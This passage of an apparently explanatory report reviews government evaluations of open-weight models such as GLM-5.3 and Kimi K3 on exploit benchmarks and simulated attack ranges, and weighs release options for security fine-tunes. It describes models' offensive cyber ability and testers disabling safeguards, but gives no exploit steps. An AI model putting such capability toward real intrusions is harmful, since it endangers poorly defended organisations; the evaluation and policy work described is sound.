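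AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it had fewer ranges than short tasks. It also cautions that a model may stall because it plans badly over a long job rather than because it lacks security knowledge, and that the ranges had no defenders watching for an attack and no penalty for setting off alarms. But AISI did little to tune its setup for the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

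CAISI reached a similar estimate from its own tests. It found GLM-5.2 comparable in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, which is four months older, but closer in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

The two governments then tested Kimi K3 together, before Moonshot AI released its weights. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code, the model never reached arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The strongest hosted models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). With partial credit for earlier stages, Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

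The model failed all 41 tasks, but it might still succeed at similar ones occasionally. If its true success rate were 7%, it would fail all 41 about one time in twenty. All 41 flaws came from one piece of software, which is unusually well defended, and the testers called their results preliminary. They had switched off the hosted models' safeguards to measure what those models could do, so the average of 20 does not show what an ordinary customer could get from them.

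On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. An attacker can fail nine times and try again on a poorly defended network that nobody is watching, so the average understates the risk to a small company with weak security.

This gap in exploitation shrank quickly. Supporters of open release cited the Kimi K3 result in the debate over GLM-5.3, but GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the same benchmark in Z.ai's tests a few weeks later. Fasano and colleagues say that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help. They also cite a September CAISI assessment that ranked it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

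Later estimates of the lag are similar. In October the research group Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 matched the best hosted models from six to seven months earlier on its own index of cyber tests (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's newest open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security measures. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and released its weights in November, so the lag was four to five months. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

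Hosted models have also improved. A week before that result, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models beat a range with stronger controls and no deliberately planted route in. With their safeguards switched off, they succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If the lag holds, an open-weight model could do the same by the spring or summer of 2027.

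A steady lag gives defenders with access to the best hosted models a few months to repair their software before similar abilities become public. Fasano and colleagues say that partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used such a period to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. But a company that cannot send its code to a hosted model gets no head start, because it receives the new abilities when attackers do.

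### Choosing what to release

A developer with a new security fine-tune has to consider what it offers attackers beyond the models that anyone can already download. A small model that only sorts scanner alerts adds almost nothing for an attacker who has GLM-5.3, but a fine-tune that made GLM-5.3 much better at exploitation would add a great deal. Developers can measure the difference by running attack tests on both the fine-tune and the best public model, although no test covers every kind of attack.

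If each developer compares a model only with the previous release, small steps can each look acceptable but add up to a large change. A fixed limit, like the risk level that OpenAI used for gpt-oss, avoids this problem. But once one developer has passed the limit, the others may see little reason to respect it.

Delaying the release of a model's weights gives defenders time to prepare. Z.ai's two-week delay let security partners try GLM-5.3 first, but it was much shorter than the four to seven months that hosted models provide. A few weeks might be enough to fix the worst flaws a model has found, but organisations that install updates slowly would need longer. A delay is also less useful if another developer releases a similar model in the meantime.

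Moonshot tried to remove some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes an unusually frank section of the launch post on how Moonshot measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. The model then matched Mythos 5 on AISI's cyber ranges.

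The result suggests that cutting exploit data leaves plenty of offensive ability in a strong general model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says that the model received substantially more reinforcement learning than Kimi K3, across hundreds of fields, and general skill at long tasks helps in an attack. The result doesn't prove that the cuts failed, because AISI's ranges test whole attacks on networks, in which writing a new exploit may be only a small part, and the model might have done even better without the cuts. Removing exploit data could also make the model worse at helping defenders prove that a flaw is real.

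A developer can also give weights only to people it has checked, as Cisco does with the smaller Antares models. This suits a narrow model with few users. However, the developer can't monitor what approved users do with the files, and a single leaked copy would undo the restriction. Vetted access to a hosted model gives the developer more control but excludes organisations whose code can't leave their own machines.

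Developers could also base release decisions on what a model is trained to do. A patch writer, a refactoring tool or an alert sorter offers attackers little they can't get elsewhere, so there is a good case for publishing it once tests show that it is not much better at attacks than its base model. A model trained to find and prove flaws needs closer testing, especially if it starts from one of the strongest open-weight models. The case for publishing is weakest for a model trained on complete exploits, because defenders can usually repair a flaw without a working attack.

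Most organisations that fine-tune a model for their own use never have to make this choice, because they can keep the weights private. Those that trained on their own vulnerabilities have a further reason to do so, since the model may reproduce details of code that is still in use. They should protect the weights as carefully as the list of flaws used to train them.
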